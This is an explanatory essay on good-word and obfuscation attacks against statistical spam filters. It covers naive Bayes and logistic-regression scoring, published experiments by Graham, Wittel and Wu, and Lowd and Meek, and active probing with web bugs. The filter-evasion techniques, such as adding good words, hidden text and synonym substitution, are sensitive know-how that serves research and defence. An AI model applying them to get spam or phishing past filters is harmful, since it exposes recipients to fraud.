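# Good-word attacks on spam filters and what they show about adversarial learning

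## How a statistical spam filter scores a message

A spam filter separates unsolicited bulk email, or spam, from legitimate mail, which the recipient wants. Many filters are statistical. They learn from labelled messages which words occur mainly in spam and which occur mainly in legitimate mail, then score each new message by the words in it. In a good-word attack, the spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds words that the filter associates with legitimate mail until the score drops far enough for the message to reach the inbox. The arithmetic behind the attack is simple enough to do by hand. The attack is a small, well-measured case of a wider problem in machine learning, in which one party trains a classifier and another alters the inputs to defeat it.

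### From written rules to word counts

Until about 2000, most filters used hand-written rules, such as blocking any message containing "be over 21". In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) argued that writing robust rules takes skill that most users lack, and that someone has to keep rewriting them because spam changes. They also objected that a rule gives only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence, even though losing a legitimate message is usually far worse than seeing one more advertisement.

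Their alternative reduced each message to a list of features, properties that a message either has or lacks. Most were single words. The researchers added about 35 phrases and 20 other properties, such as the sender's type of domain, and kept the 500 features that best separated junk from legitimate mail. In a week-long trial on one user's mail, the filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of those three was a junk message that somebody had forwarded to the user with a comment on top, and the other two were news stories of little interest.

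The programmer Paul Graham reached the same conclusion after six months of writing rules. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly caught only 1.2% of his other mail. Catching the last few percent of spam was hard, and each stricter rule blocked more legitimate mail. He then counted words in about 4,000 spams and 4,000 legitimate messages and found that "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

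*An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) tested both kinds of filter on one person's mail, which contained 481 spams and 618 legitimate messages. Based on counts calculated from the paper's percentages, the 58 keyword patterns in Microsoft Outlook 2000 missed 226 spams and blocked 13 legitimate messages. A learned filter that also blocked 13 legitimate messages missed 102 spams. The learned filter may have done better partly because it was trained on the same person's mail, while the Outlook patterns came ready-made, but easy personal tuning was one of the reasons to want a learned filter.

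### Naive Bayes as a list of weights

The learned filters in these studies all use naive Bayes, which starts from word counts. Suppose the training mail holds 1,000 spams and 1,000 legitimate messages, and "refinance" occurs in 200 of the spams and 10 of the legitimate messages. The word appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 20. If the filter initially treats spam and legitimate mail as equally likely, the odds of spam are 1, and the presence of "refinance" raises them to 20. This follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old odds by the ratio to get the new odds.

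A second word makes trouble. An exact calculation would need to know how often "refinance" and "cheap" occur together, then the same for every set of three words and four words, and no mail archive is large enough to supply those counts. Naive Bayes gets around this by assuming that, within spam and within legitimate mail, each word occurs independently of all the others. Each word then contributes its own ratio, and the ratios multiply:

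odds of spam = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × the product, over the words present, of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)

Here P(word | spam) is the fraction of spams that contain the word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The constant b is the log of the prior odds, the odds before the filter has looked at any words. Each x is 1 if the word is in the message and 0 if it is not, and each w is the log of that word's ratio. The filter blocks the message when the sum exceeds a fixed threshold. Lowd and Meek point out in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that a naive Bayes filter, although derived from probability theory, is just a list of weights and a threshold. Bad words, which are more common in spam, have positive weights, and good words, which are more common in legitimate mail, have negative weights. Any filter that adds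 up weights and compares the sum with a threshold is called a linear filter, however its weights were set.

The sum above leaves out absent words, as does the derivation in *Pretzel* (2016), a paper on filtering encrypted email. A stricter version also counts absence as evidence. "Refinance" is missing from 80% of the spams and 99% of the legitimate messages, so its absence multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. The score has the same form, but the constant b now includes the absence terms for all words, and the weight of "refinance" becomes the log of 24.75 instead of the log of 20. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* compares five such variants.

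The independence assumption is false, as the people who used it acknowledged. In Graham's mail, "sex" gave a 0.97 probability of spam and "sexy" gave 0.99, and his filter combined the two into 0.9997. But messages with one of those words are more likely to contain the other, so the filter was partly counting the same evidence twice. Sahami and colleagues also doubted that their filter's probabilities were accurate. The method still works tolerably because a filter only has to put each message on the right side of the threshold, and an exaggerated probability is often on the right side.

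### An example filter

The filter below is an invented example with eight words and round numbers. It starts with prior odds of 1, uses only the listed words that appear in a message, and blocks the message when the odds of spam exceed 9.

| Word | Multiplies the odds of spam by | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| refinance | 20 | +3.00 |
| cheap | 5 | +1.61 |
| click | 4 | +1.39 |
| offer | 2 | +0.69 |
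| regards | 2/3 | −0.41 |
| thanks | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| attached | 1/5 | −1.61 |
| meeting | 1/20 | −3.00 |

The log of the prior odds is 0 and the log of the threshold is about 2.20. A message reading "refinance cheap click" has odds of 20 × 5 × 4 = 400, or a log score of about 6.0, so the filter blocks it. "Thanks, meeting attached" has odds of 1/400, so the filter lets it through.

The odds for the strongest bad word are close to those of a real one. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) gives "refinance" a spam probability of 0.9612, or odds of about 25. The threshold also comes from Graham, who treated a message as spam when its probability passed 0.9, which is equivalent to odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

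### Maximum entropy filters

The other important filter in the early attack experiments is the maximum entropy (maxent) filter, which is the same as logistic regression when there are two classes of mail. Like naive Bayes, it has a constant, a weight for each word, and a threshold, but it chooses the weights differently. Naive Bayes computes each word's weight from that word's counts alone, while maxent fits all the weights together to make the correct labels of the training messages as probable as possible given their words.

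One common way to set the weights is to start them all at zero and go through the training messages in turn. For each message, the program adds up the weights of its words to get a score s and converts it to a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It then changes the weight of every word in the message by a small amount proportional to the true label (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate mail) minus p. The weights rise after a spam message that scored too low and fall after a legitimate message that scored too high. In *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training*, Goodman and Yih (2006) trained a filter by this kind of gradient descent, using only the words in subject lines and headers. It would have placed first on one measure and second on another in a public test on the Enron spam corpus.

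Fitting the weights jointly removes much of the double counting. If "refinance" and "mortgage" always occur together, each with a ratio of 20, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 400, although the pair is no better evidence than either word alone. In maxent, the two weights only have to add up to about the log of 20. A fit that penalizes large weights splits that sum evenly, so each word multiplies the odds by roughly 4.5.

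According to *Partitioned Logistic Regression for Spam Filtering* (2008), logistic regression is often more accurate than naive Bayes, and provably so as the amount of training data grows without limit, while naive Bayes takes little computation to train. Lowd and Meek trained both on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users and set both to block the same share of legitimate mail. The logistic regression (maxent) filter missed 31% fewer spams, but it also gave some good words much larger weights, which is a liability when a spammer is looking for such words.

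All of these scores become less reliable when new mail differs from the training mail. *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (2010), which applies the same kind of classifier to web pages, treats the score as an estimate of the log odds and warns that a mismatch between training and test examples is likely to bias it. A spammer who rewrites messages to get past the filter creates such a mismatch on purpose.

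### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A filter makes a false positive error when it blocks a legitimate message and a false negative error when it lets a spam message through. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of spam messages that it lets through.

With the weights fixed, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the example filter receives a spam that reads "click offer", with odds of 8, and a friend's note that contains "cheap", "offer" and "regards", with odds of 5 × 2 × 2/3, or about 6.7. At a threshold of 9, both get through, and the spam is a false negative. At 7, the filter classifies both correctly. At 6, it blocks both, and the friend's note is a false positive. A real filter scores thousands of messages, and no threshold separates all the spam from all the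 legitimate mail.

Where to put it depends on what each error costs. If blocking one legitimate message is as bad as letting through λ spams, the best rule is to block when the odds exceed λ, provided that the filter's odds are accurate. Sahami and colleagues blocked only above a probability of 99.9%, which makes λ equal to 999. Androutsopoulos and colleagues thought this reasonable if the system deletes blocked mail unread. They proposed 9 for a system that returns a blocked message to its sender with a request to send it again to a private address, and 1 if the recipient does not care about the sender's trouble. Their results for the plain version of their filter, converted from percentages into counts, show what each choice costs:

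| Filter blocks above odds of | Legitimate messages blocked, of 618 | Spams missed, of 481 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 (3.4%) | 77 (16.0%) |
| 9 | 13 (2.1%) | 102 (21.2%) |
| 999 | 3 (0.5%) | 255 (53.0%) |

The researchers also picked the best number of words for each threshold (50, 100 and 700), so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but the direction is clear. At λ = 999, the last row is worse than having no filter, because one blocked legitimate message counts for more than all 481 spams. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested a filter on a second collection, built around a linguistics mailing list, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. At λ = 999, their filter beat having no filter only when it used exactly 300 words, and they doubted that anyone could find such a setting in practice.

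Another way to favour legitimate mail is to lower the word weights themselves. Graham did this by counting every word in his legitimate mail twice, and he argued in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) that any filter should have some adjustable setting of this kind. Most operators favour legitimate mail strongly, and according to *Learning at Low False Positive Rates* (2006), most spam filters run at a very low false positive rate.

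This caution helps the attacker. The spammer who wrote "refinance cheap click" would have to cut the odds by a factor of 400 with a threshold of 1, but only by a factor of about 45 with a threshold of 9. Lowd and Meek saw the same effect when they briefly lowered the false positive rate of their filters from 10% to 5%. The filters blocked less legitimate mail but became more vulnerable to added good words.

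### Evidence that adds up can be cancelled

Suppose the spammer adds the word "meeting" to "refinance cheap click". The odds fall from 400 to 20, and the filter still blocks the message. Adding "attached" as well lowers them to 4, and the message passes. The spammer has removed nothing, so the recipient can still read the whole pitch. This works because a linear filter judges a message only by its total score, and a large enough negative weight can offset any positive one. A hand-written rule to block every message containing "refinance" would have stopped this message no matter how many innocent words the spammer added.

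Adding good words to get a message past a trained filter is a form of evasion, in which the attacker changes the message but not the filter. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the filter learns the wrong weights.

The designers wanted innocent words to cancel suspicious ones because this protects legitimate mail. Graham was pleased that an otherwise innocent message with the word "sex" in it would reach him. But the cancelling also let a spam into his inbox before anyone had attacked his filter. The message happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", all words from his ordinary correspondence. Each had a spam probability of 0.01, so together they divided the odds that the message was spam by about 9.5 billion. The three worst words, "guarantee", "cgi" and "prices", had multiplied the odds by only about 22,000.

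Graham did not think that spammers could do this deliberately. His filter scored only the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from neutral, so padding a message with bland words would achieve nothing. (This also makes his filter not strictly linear, because a strong new word can push another out of the fifteen.) Especially innocent words would work, such as the nicknames of a recipient's friends, but Graham says in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that these differ from person to person and that spammers have no way of finding them out.

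His defence depends mostly on that claim, which is much stronger for a filter trained on one person's mail than for one that serves millions of accounts with a single list of weights. The number of good words a spammer needs also depends on how strong the words are. A spammer who knows the example filter's best words needs two of them to get "refinance cheap click" delivered, while one who could find only words as weak as "regards" would need ten different ones.

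## Changing a message without feedback from the filter

In a passive attack, a spammer changes messages without learning which versions the filter blocks. Graham pointed out in 2003 that spammers can get past a filter that adds up evidence from words only by using fewer bad words or adding more good ones. Spammers were already trying both, but his own filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam. Later tests mostly confirmed that disguising bad words does little to help spammers. Adding good words worked better, at least against a filter that many people share.

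### Disguising bad words

The easiest way to hide bad words from a filter is to write them so that a person can read them but a program can't. *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) collects examples from real spam. It includes "M O R T G A G E" with a space after every letter, "V1DE0 T4PE" with digits in place of letters, and "millionaire" with an HTML comment in the middle, which mail programs don't display. One spammer cut an advertisement into vertical strips and set them side by side in a table, so the screen showed ordinary lines of text but the source contained only fragments such as "ipl" and "niv". Others wrote web addresses in hexadecimal, sent the advertisement as a picture, or put it inside JavaScript that wrote it out when the recipient opened the message.

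Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, sorted these tricks by how they interfere with filtering. A filter has to split a message into words before it can look up their weights, and a tokenization attack disrupts this step, for instance by breaking up words with spaces or HTML layout. An obfuscation attack disguises the content by swapping letters or using an encoding that email and web pages allow. Wittel and Wu used the term "statistical attack" only for added material meant to shift the score. They called such an attack weak if the material is random, and strong if the spammer makes an educated guess about what the filter counts as good.

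Disguising a bad word works only until the filter has been trained on a few spams that contain the disguise. The filter counts each spelling as a separate word, and since almost nobody writes "V1agra" in a legitimate message, that spelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than "Viagra". In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" had .9998. Those are odds of about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1, so a spammer who replaced "Viagra" with "V1agra" multiplied the message's odds of being spam by roughly 77. Graham admitted that the gap would be smaller for most people, because much of his legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned Viagra.

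Breaking words into fragments did not help spammers either. The letter S alone in a subject line had a spam probability of .9427 in Graham's filter, because legitimate mail rarely contains pieces of words. Replacing text with a picture also failed, because the message still needed HTML code to display the picture and a web address to fetch it from, and both had high spam probabilities. A misspelling could help only a spammer who was nearly the first to use it, because the filter had already learned it by the time others sent it.

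Filter authors could also undo a disguise before counting words. POPFile deleted HTML comments, converted encoded web addresses to a standard form, and joined spaced-out letters, so that "M O R T G A G E" had the same weight as "mortgage". Each new trick required new code, and in January 2003 Graham-Cumming still had no good way to handle JavaScript. Graham's approach of counting the fragments that disguises left behind avoided this work, but it needed a few examples of each disguise first.

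### How long spammers kept using the tricks

If disguises make spam easier to catch, spammers should eventually drop them. Early counts give conflicting evidence on whether they did. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) analysed 28 million spams that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% contained a trick, but the share with no tricks was growing, and HTML comments were becoming rarer. He concluded that some spammers had noticed that tricks made their messages easier to identify as spam.

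Spam sent to Hotmail users showed the opposite trend. Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compared two samples taken about a year apart, according to a SpamAssassin developer's notes from a conference, posted on the Apache wiki (2004). The average spam message contained 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004, and the share that obscured words rose to 20%. These results may not conflict with Sophos's count, because Sophos gathered its spam through decoy addresses, Hulten used messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled, and the two may have counted different things as tricks.

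Pu and Webb's 2006 study covers a longer period, using spam from January 2003 to January 2006. They used SpamAssassin, a filter that combines word statistics with hundreds of written tests, each of which looks for one feature of how a spam is constructed. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, Pu and Webb followed 495 of these tests and found that 236 of the techniques they detect died out, 64 persisted, and 195 fluctuated or showed mixed trends. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 spams from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of the techniques as extinct. The finding that about half die out is weaker than it sounds, because Pu and Webb did not publish their rule for sorting the techniques, and Irwin and Friedman's own rule also counts a technique as extinct if it was hardly ever present.

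Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, tried to find out whether the filters were driving the change. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spams from 1998 to 2010, and compared how common each technique was before and after the release that first detected it. HTML disguises became popular in 2003 and declined after a 2004 release began detecting them. Subject lines in all capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin started detecting them.

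Most of the techniques did become rarer after detection, which fits the idea that spammers respond to filters. It isn't proof, because developers write a rule when a trick is common, and a trick at its peak can only become rarer. The study also covers written rules and not learned weights, so it can't show how quickly spammers reacted to a filter like Graham's. Many spammers seem not to have used any of these techniques. About 41% of the messages fell into a group that nearly every release caught at a high rate, and Guerra and colleagues suspected that these were spams that contained the word "Viagra" undisguised.

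### Saying the same thing in other words

Graham thought spammers were likely to succeed in using fewer bad words only if they rewrote the pitch in less suspicious language, and he doubted that many would manage it. A mortgage advertisement would have to avoid "lenders" (.9862) and "mortgage" (.9995) and use euphemisms that no earlier mortgage spammer had used. He also suspected that polite wording would sell less. Spam software could insert or misspell words automatically, but it could not rewrite a message. Graham said "it would take AI to do that", and language models that could do it later became available.

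The spammer's other option was to write very little. Graham was already receiving messages that contained only a greeting, an invitation to look at something, and a link to a website with the sales pitch. His filter caught nearly all of these as well, mainly from their headers, but they made up most of the 0.3% of spam that it missed. He took this as a good sign, because spammers lose some customers with every extra click.

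In 2007, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues automated a crude form of rewriting in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*. They trained SpamAssassin's word statistics on about 18,000 spams and 12,000 legitimate messages and used the resulting probabilities as a stand-in for the victim's filter. For each word in a spam with a spam probability above 60%, their program looked for alternatives in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Many words belong to several groups ("car" can mean an automobile or an elevator cabin), so the program first used language-processing software to guess the word's part of speech and intended sense. It then substituted the candidate with the lowest spam probability.

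This can work only if the stand-in filter resembles the real one. The researchers argued that it would, because spammers send much the same messages to everybody. In three archives of spam from 2006, about 80 of the 100 most common words in one month were also among the top 100 of another month. That is decent evidence that filters share bad words. It isn't evidence that they share good words, which come from each recipient's legitimate mail, but a synonym only has to be less bad than the word it replaces to help.

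The researchers took 100 spams from May 2007, removed the formatting and all the headers except the subject line, and gave different versions to three filters. These included Gmail and DSPAM, which relies heavily on word statistics.

| Version of the 100 spams | Missed by SpamAssassin | Missed by DSPAM | Missed by Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Synonyms for words above 80% | 30 | 46 | 22 |
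| Synonyms for words above 60% | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Same, plus look-alike characters in the worst words | 32 | 56 | 23 |

DSPAM missed more than twice as many messages after the substitution, while the increase was much smaller for the other two filters. The attack did work on SpamAssassin's word statistics, which gave the highest possible spam score to 30% of the original messages but only 2% of the rewritten ones. SpamAssassin was less affected overall because it also checks links against a list of addresses known from spam. A single listed link could add more than 10 points to a message, and 5 points were enough to block it. Without the original headers, all three filters had less information than usual, which may be why they missed so many of the unaltered messages.

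The last row of the table supports Graham's view of misspellings, since adding look-alike characters got at most three more messages past the filter than synonyms alone. The program used these characters only when a word had no suitable synonym, which happened 23% of the time. Brand names such as "Viagra" have none. Some replacements were odd. The program changed "weight loss results" to "weight passing results" and "link" to "nexus". Karlberger and colleagues suggested having a person pick out the versions that read well, but they did not test whether recipients would still respond to those versions.

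### Adding good words, in view or hidden

Adding words avoids all this because the pitch stays the same. The simplest method is to put a paragraph of unrelated words at the end of the message. In January 2004, Delio (2004) quoted Anthony Baxter, a developer of the SpamBayes filter, who estimated that at least half of the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of random text. Not long before, he had seen only one or two such messages a week. This was one person's impression, but other observers described the same trend.

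Spammers can also add words that the recipient never sees. Graham-Cumming's 2003 collection includes white text on a white background and a news report about weapons inspections in Iraq placed inside a fake HTML tag, which browsers ignore. Another message contained an essay on the letting of farms in plain text and a mortgage offer in HTML. Most mail programs show only the HTML. In the Sophos data, hidden good words were still popular, while HTML comments were becoming less common. Hulten found a related trick at Hotmail, where 10% of spams in 2004 contained links to innocent websites, up from none the year before.

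Attackers still use hidden text. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group at the networking company Cisco, calls it "hidden text salting" and reported an increase in January 2025. Later that year, its *Too salty to handle* described the technique as widespread in malicious email. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million messages since April 2026 from one phishing campaign that promised gift cards and shopping rewards. The messages contained hidden text meant to mislead both older filters and newer AI-based ones. Both companies sell email security. Barracuda's figure counts messages it detected, so it measures attempts rather than successful evasions.

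Hiding the words can backfire on the spammer, because a filter can learn to treat hidden text as a sign of spam. Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam and other email threats than in legitimate mail. In 2003, POPFile was already tracking font and background colours so that it could ignore text the recipient couldn't see.

### A dispute about whether added words work

In the early 2000s, people disagreed about whether added words helped spam get delivered, and vendors' answers tended to favor their own products. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the claims, using "poisoning" to cover evasion as well. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, said that innocent words let spam slip past Bayesian filters. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that such tricks had little or no effect, and Paul Graham agreed.

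Graham explained why added text did little to help spam get past his filter. Most words picked at random from a dictionary had never occurred in his mail, so the filter gave them a near-neutral probability of 0.4. Extracts from books and news articles didn't look like spam, but they didn't look much like his correspondence either. Random names in the "From" line made matters worse for the spammer, because Graham got plenty of legitimate mail from strangers, but none from anyone called Krystal or Louella.

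Graham-Cumming tested this on POPFile and presented the result at a conference in 2004. He added random words to a short spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He did find effective words when he had feedback from his test messages, but that is an active attack. The same year, Wittel and Wu got a very different result with another filter.

They started from a one-line advertisement for an anti-spyware program with a link below it. To this they added between 10 and 400 words, drawn either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words from which they had removed the spammy ones. For each length and each source they generated 1,000 variants. They ran these through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, after training both on 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate messages from public archives. SpamBayes can classify a message as spam, as legitimate, or as "unsure". Its verdicts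 on each 1,000 variants were as follows, with all the rest classified as spam:

| Words added | Dictionary words: legitimate | Dictionary words: unsure | Common words: legitimate | Common words: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 516 | 0 | 984 |
| 100 | 0 | 978 | 943 | 57 |
| 200 | 269 | 731 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 142 | 1,000 | 0 |

With 100 common words, 943 of the 1,000 variants passed. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, since 735 still passed. Graham-Cumming later said of the experiment that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes, but that is true only if messages classified as "unsure" count.

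CRM114 caught every variant of both kinds. Adding common words even raised its spam score, and the typical score rose as Wittel and Wu added more of them. CRM114 uses sequences of words as well as single words, which probably explains the difference. "Would", "people" and "after" may each be common in legitimate mail, but a random string of such words contains few sequences that a real correspondent would write. Wittel and Wu also suspected that some of their strings contained sequences that the filter had learned to treat as bad.

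The SpamBayes result surprised the people who worked on the filter. On their mailing list, Montanaro (2004) objected in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* that common words should have probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that the filter mostly ignores. In the same discussion, Epler (2004) looked up the 100 most common English words in his own filter and found that some strongly indicated spam and few more than slightly indicated legitimate mail. But when Meyer (2004) repeated the experiment with mail from the same public archives, the results were worse than he had hoped. With 100 common words, 781 of 1,000 variants passed and the other 219 were classified as unsure. His filter had given the unaltered advertisement a spam score of only .93, whereas Wittel and Wu's had given it 1.0.

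Other critics objected that Wittel and Wu's messages had almost no headers, which record who sent an email, by what route and with what software. Bayesian filters get much of their evidence from headers. The SpamAssassin developer who took the conference notes raised this objection, and one of the researchers then explained that the spam and the legitimate mail came from different archives. With the headers left in, the test would have been too easy, because the filter could have told the two kinds apart by the names of the mail servers alone. Removing the headers made the test too hard. The underlying problem was that nobody had a large public collection in which both kinds of mail came from the same inboxes.

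The size of the advertisement also matters, because a single sentence with a link contains very few bad words for the good words to cancel. Wittel and Wu's experiment shows that adding common words can defeat a real filter under favourable conditions, but not how many words an ordinary spam message would need.

### Lowd and Meek's measurements on Hotmail

Lowd and Meek had spam and legitimate messages from the same inboxes with their headers intact, which the earlier experiments lacked. Hotmail had asked volunteers to label some of the messages they received as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek's 500,000 training messages all dated from before May 1, 2004. They held back 10,000 of these while choosing the settings, then tested on another 10,000 messages that a different set of users had received in the first eight days of May. No volunteer had labelled enough mail to train a personal filter,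 so the same weights applied to everyone.

The features were all the words and other strings in subject lines and message bodies, plus many properties of the headers. After dropping features that occurred fewer than ten times, Lowd and Meek had just under 290,000. They set the thresholds of the naive Bayes and maxent filters so that each blocked 10% of legitimate messages. That rate is too high for a real mail service, but Lowd and Meek attributed part of it to users mislabelling messages and disagreeing about what spam is. Their filters were more vulnerable when the rate was lowered to 5%, so an attacker would probably need to add fewer words than they report to get past a filter with a realistic threshold.

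The two filters' weights were on different scales, so the researchers needed a common unit. They took the spams that a filter correctly blocked, found the median score, and measured how far it lay above the threshold. Then they divided all of that filter's weights by this distance:

scaled weight = original weight / (median score of blocked spam − threshold)

On the new scale, the median blocked spam scores 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose scaled weights sum to −1 lowers its score to the threshold and gets it through the filter, along with every blocked spam that scored lower. These words therefore get half of the blocked spam through. A word with a scaled weight of −0.01 provides 1% of the reduction needed.

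The example filter from the previous section scored "refinance cheap click" about 3.8 above the threshold. If that message were the median blocked spam, "meeting" would have a scaled weight of −3.00/3.8, or about −0.79, and "attached" would have about −0.42. Adding both words would contribute −1.21, and anything below −1 is enough to bring the message under the threshold.

The average good feature had about the same weight in both Hotmail filters, −0.024 in naive Bayes and −0.023 in maxent. But the strongest good feature provided 13% of the weight needed to get the median spam past the naive Bayes filter, and 63% of the weight needed for the maxent filter. A spammer with a copy of the maxent weights could therefore have gotten the median spam through by adding very few words. A passive attacker has no copy and has to guess which words to add, and Lowd and Meek compared three ways of guessing.

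### Random, frequent and distinctive words

The crudest method is to pick words at random from a dictionary. About 23,000 of the filters' features were in the English dictionary that Lowd and Meek used. The average weight of these words was positive in both filters, so adding random words made a message look more like spam. Adding 132 random words would have doubled the median spam's distance above the threshold in the naive Bayes filter, and adding 555 would have done the same in the maxent filter.

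Graham had expected random words to be roughly neutral, but they made messages look more like spam to the filter. Lowd and Meek's explanation, taken from Graham-Cumming, is that many spams already contained random words. Suppose one spam in ten contains 50 words drawn from a dictionary of 25,000. Any given word in that dictionary then turns up in about one spam in 5,000. A rare word such as "macabre", which appeared in one of Graham-Cumming's specimens, might occur in only one legitimate message in 20,000. That would make it four times as common in spam, and the filter would give it a positive weight. Spammers who added random words had therefore ruined the tactic for other spammers, much as they had with misspellings.

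Wittel and Wu's SpamBayes filter let through hundreds of variants with 200 or more dictionary words, which seems to contradict this. But it was trained on only 3,000 spam messages, perhaps too few for most dictionary words to count as evidence of spam. Wittel and Wu attributed their disagreement with Graham-Cumming to differences in the training mail or in how the filters compute their scores.

The next method uses frequent words. The researchers assumed that an ordinary spammer can't get much legitimate mail, so they took word counts from public sources: 1987 Reuters news articles, written and spoken British English, and 1992 messages from USENET, a network of online discussion groups. They used the 1,000 most frequent words from each source, or 865 for USENET.

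Finally, they ranked the words from the same sources by their frequency in ordinary English divided by their frequency in spam. Spam is easy to collect, and they used a public archive of spam from April 2004. They left out the few words that never appeared in the archive and kept the 1,000 words with the highest ratios, or 250 for USENET.

These figures are the number of words needed to get the median blocked spam message past the filter. Lowd and Meek calculated them from the weight of a typical word on each list.

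| Source of the words | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, maxent | Highest ratios, naive Bayes | Highest ratios, maxent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| USENET | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Frequent words work better than random ones, but the attack is still hardly practical. In seven of the eight cases, the spammer would need more words than the list contained. Frequent words are also common in spam, so their weights are close to zero. Suppose that "the" makes up 6% of the words in ordinary English and 5% of those in spam. The ratio of the two frequencies is only 1.2. A much rarer word that occurs 50 times per million words in English and once per million in spam has a ratio of 50.

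Ranking by ratio works much better because it imitates the way in which naive Bayes computes its weights:

naive Bayes weight = log (share of spams with the word / share of legitimate messages with the word)

spammer's estimate = log (frequency in collected spam / frequency in public English)

The spammer can estimate the fraction's numerator well because collections of spam are much alike, but the denominator is a rougher guess because news articles differ from email. Lowd and Meek note that the calculation would give the exact weights if the spammer had the filter's own training mail and settings.

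The guess doesn't have to be very accurate. If 112 words get the median spam past the naive Bayes filter, each word needs to provide, on average, only about 0.9% of the required change in score. That is little more than a third as strong as the filter's average good feature, and about a fifteenth as strong as its best. The 149 words that worked against maxent were weaker still, at about 0.7% each. The ranking found words that were reliably but only slightly good, and a linear filter lets any number of small weights add up. The inaccuracy of the guess makes the spammer's message 100 or 150 words longer.

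The best source of words for one filter was the worst for the other. Lowd and Meek don't explain this, but the reason may be how the filters set their weights. In naive Bayes, a fairly rare word from a news article can get a strong weight if the few messages that contain it are nearly all legitimate. Maxent penalizes large weights, so it keeps a rare word's weight near zero unless the word helps to classify enough messages. The USENET list contained only very common words, so most of them had appeared in the training messages often enough for maxent to give them substantial weights.

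A passive attacker cannot know which filter a message will face. With the Reuters list, the attacker would need 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maxent. The spoken English and USENET lists were safer choices, since neither required more than 257 words against either filter.

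## Finding good words by sending test messages

A spammer who can see which messages a filter blocks can test words instead of guessing which ones are good. In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages, or queries, and uses the results to choose words for the real mailing. Graham-Cumming tried this on one user's filter in 2004. Lowd and Meek then developed a method that yields much more information per query.

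### Ten thousand messages to one inbox

Graham-Cumming sent a single POPFile user 10,000 copies of a short spam, with random words added to each. Each message contained a web bug, a remote image whose address identifies the message. When the recipient opens the message, the mail program fetches the image, and the sender's server records the request. Whenever a message got through, Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the words he had added to it. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam past the user's filter. Atwood's *POPFile vs. POPFile* describes the result as an "evil" POPFile defeating the good one.

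The words worked because they were typical of one person's mail. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and the programmer Tim Peters guessed that Graham-Cumming had once stayed at a Marriott in Berkshire for a conference. Peters (2004) wrote in *spam classification breaker* that the words carried no weight in his own filter. This supports Graham's view that the best good words differ from person to person, but contradicts his claim that spammers cannot find them.

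Some of those words could be found without any queries. In the same discussion, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that around 40% of the uncommon words that appeared near his email address in public were purely good words to his filter. He found this method less effective than using feedback, but practical. Peters had occasionally seen spam sent as a reply to the recipient's post on a public mailing list, with the whole original message attached. He thought such spam would almost certainly pass the filter, but would make people angry instead of selling them anything.

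Graham-Cumming himself called the 10,000-message attack impractical. Readers of Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) gave several reasons. Every blocked test message gives the filter another example of the same sales pitch, so later tests are less likely to pass. Few people who run a Bayesian filter leave remote images on. The spammer would also need a separate word list for every recipient. Another reader answered that this last objection fails when a company shares one filter, because the spammer can spread the tests over many employees and use the resulting words on all of them.

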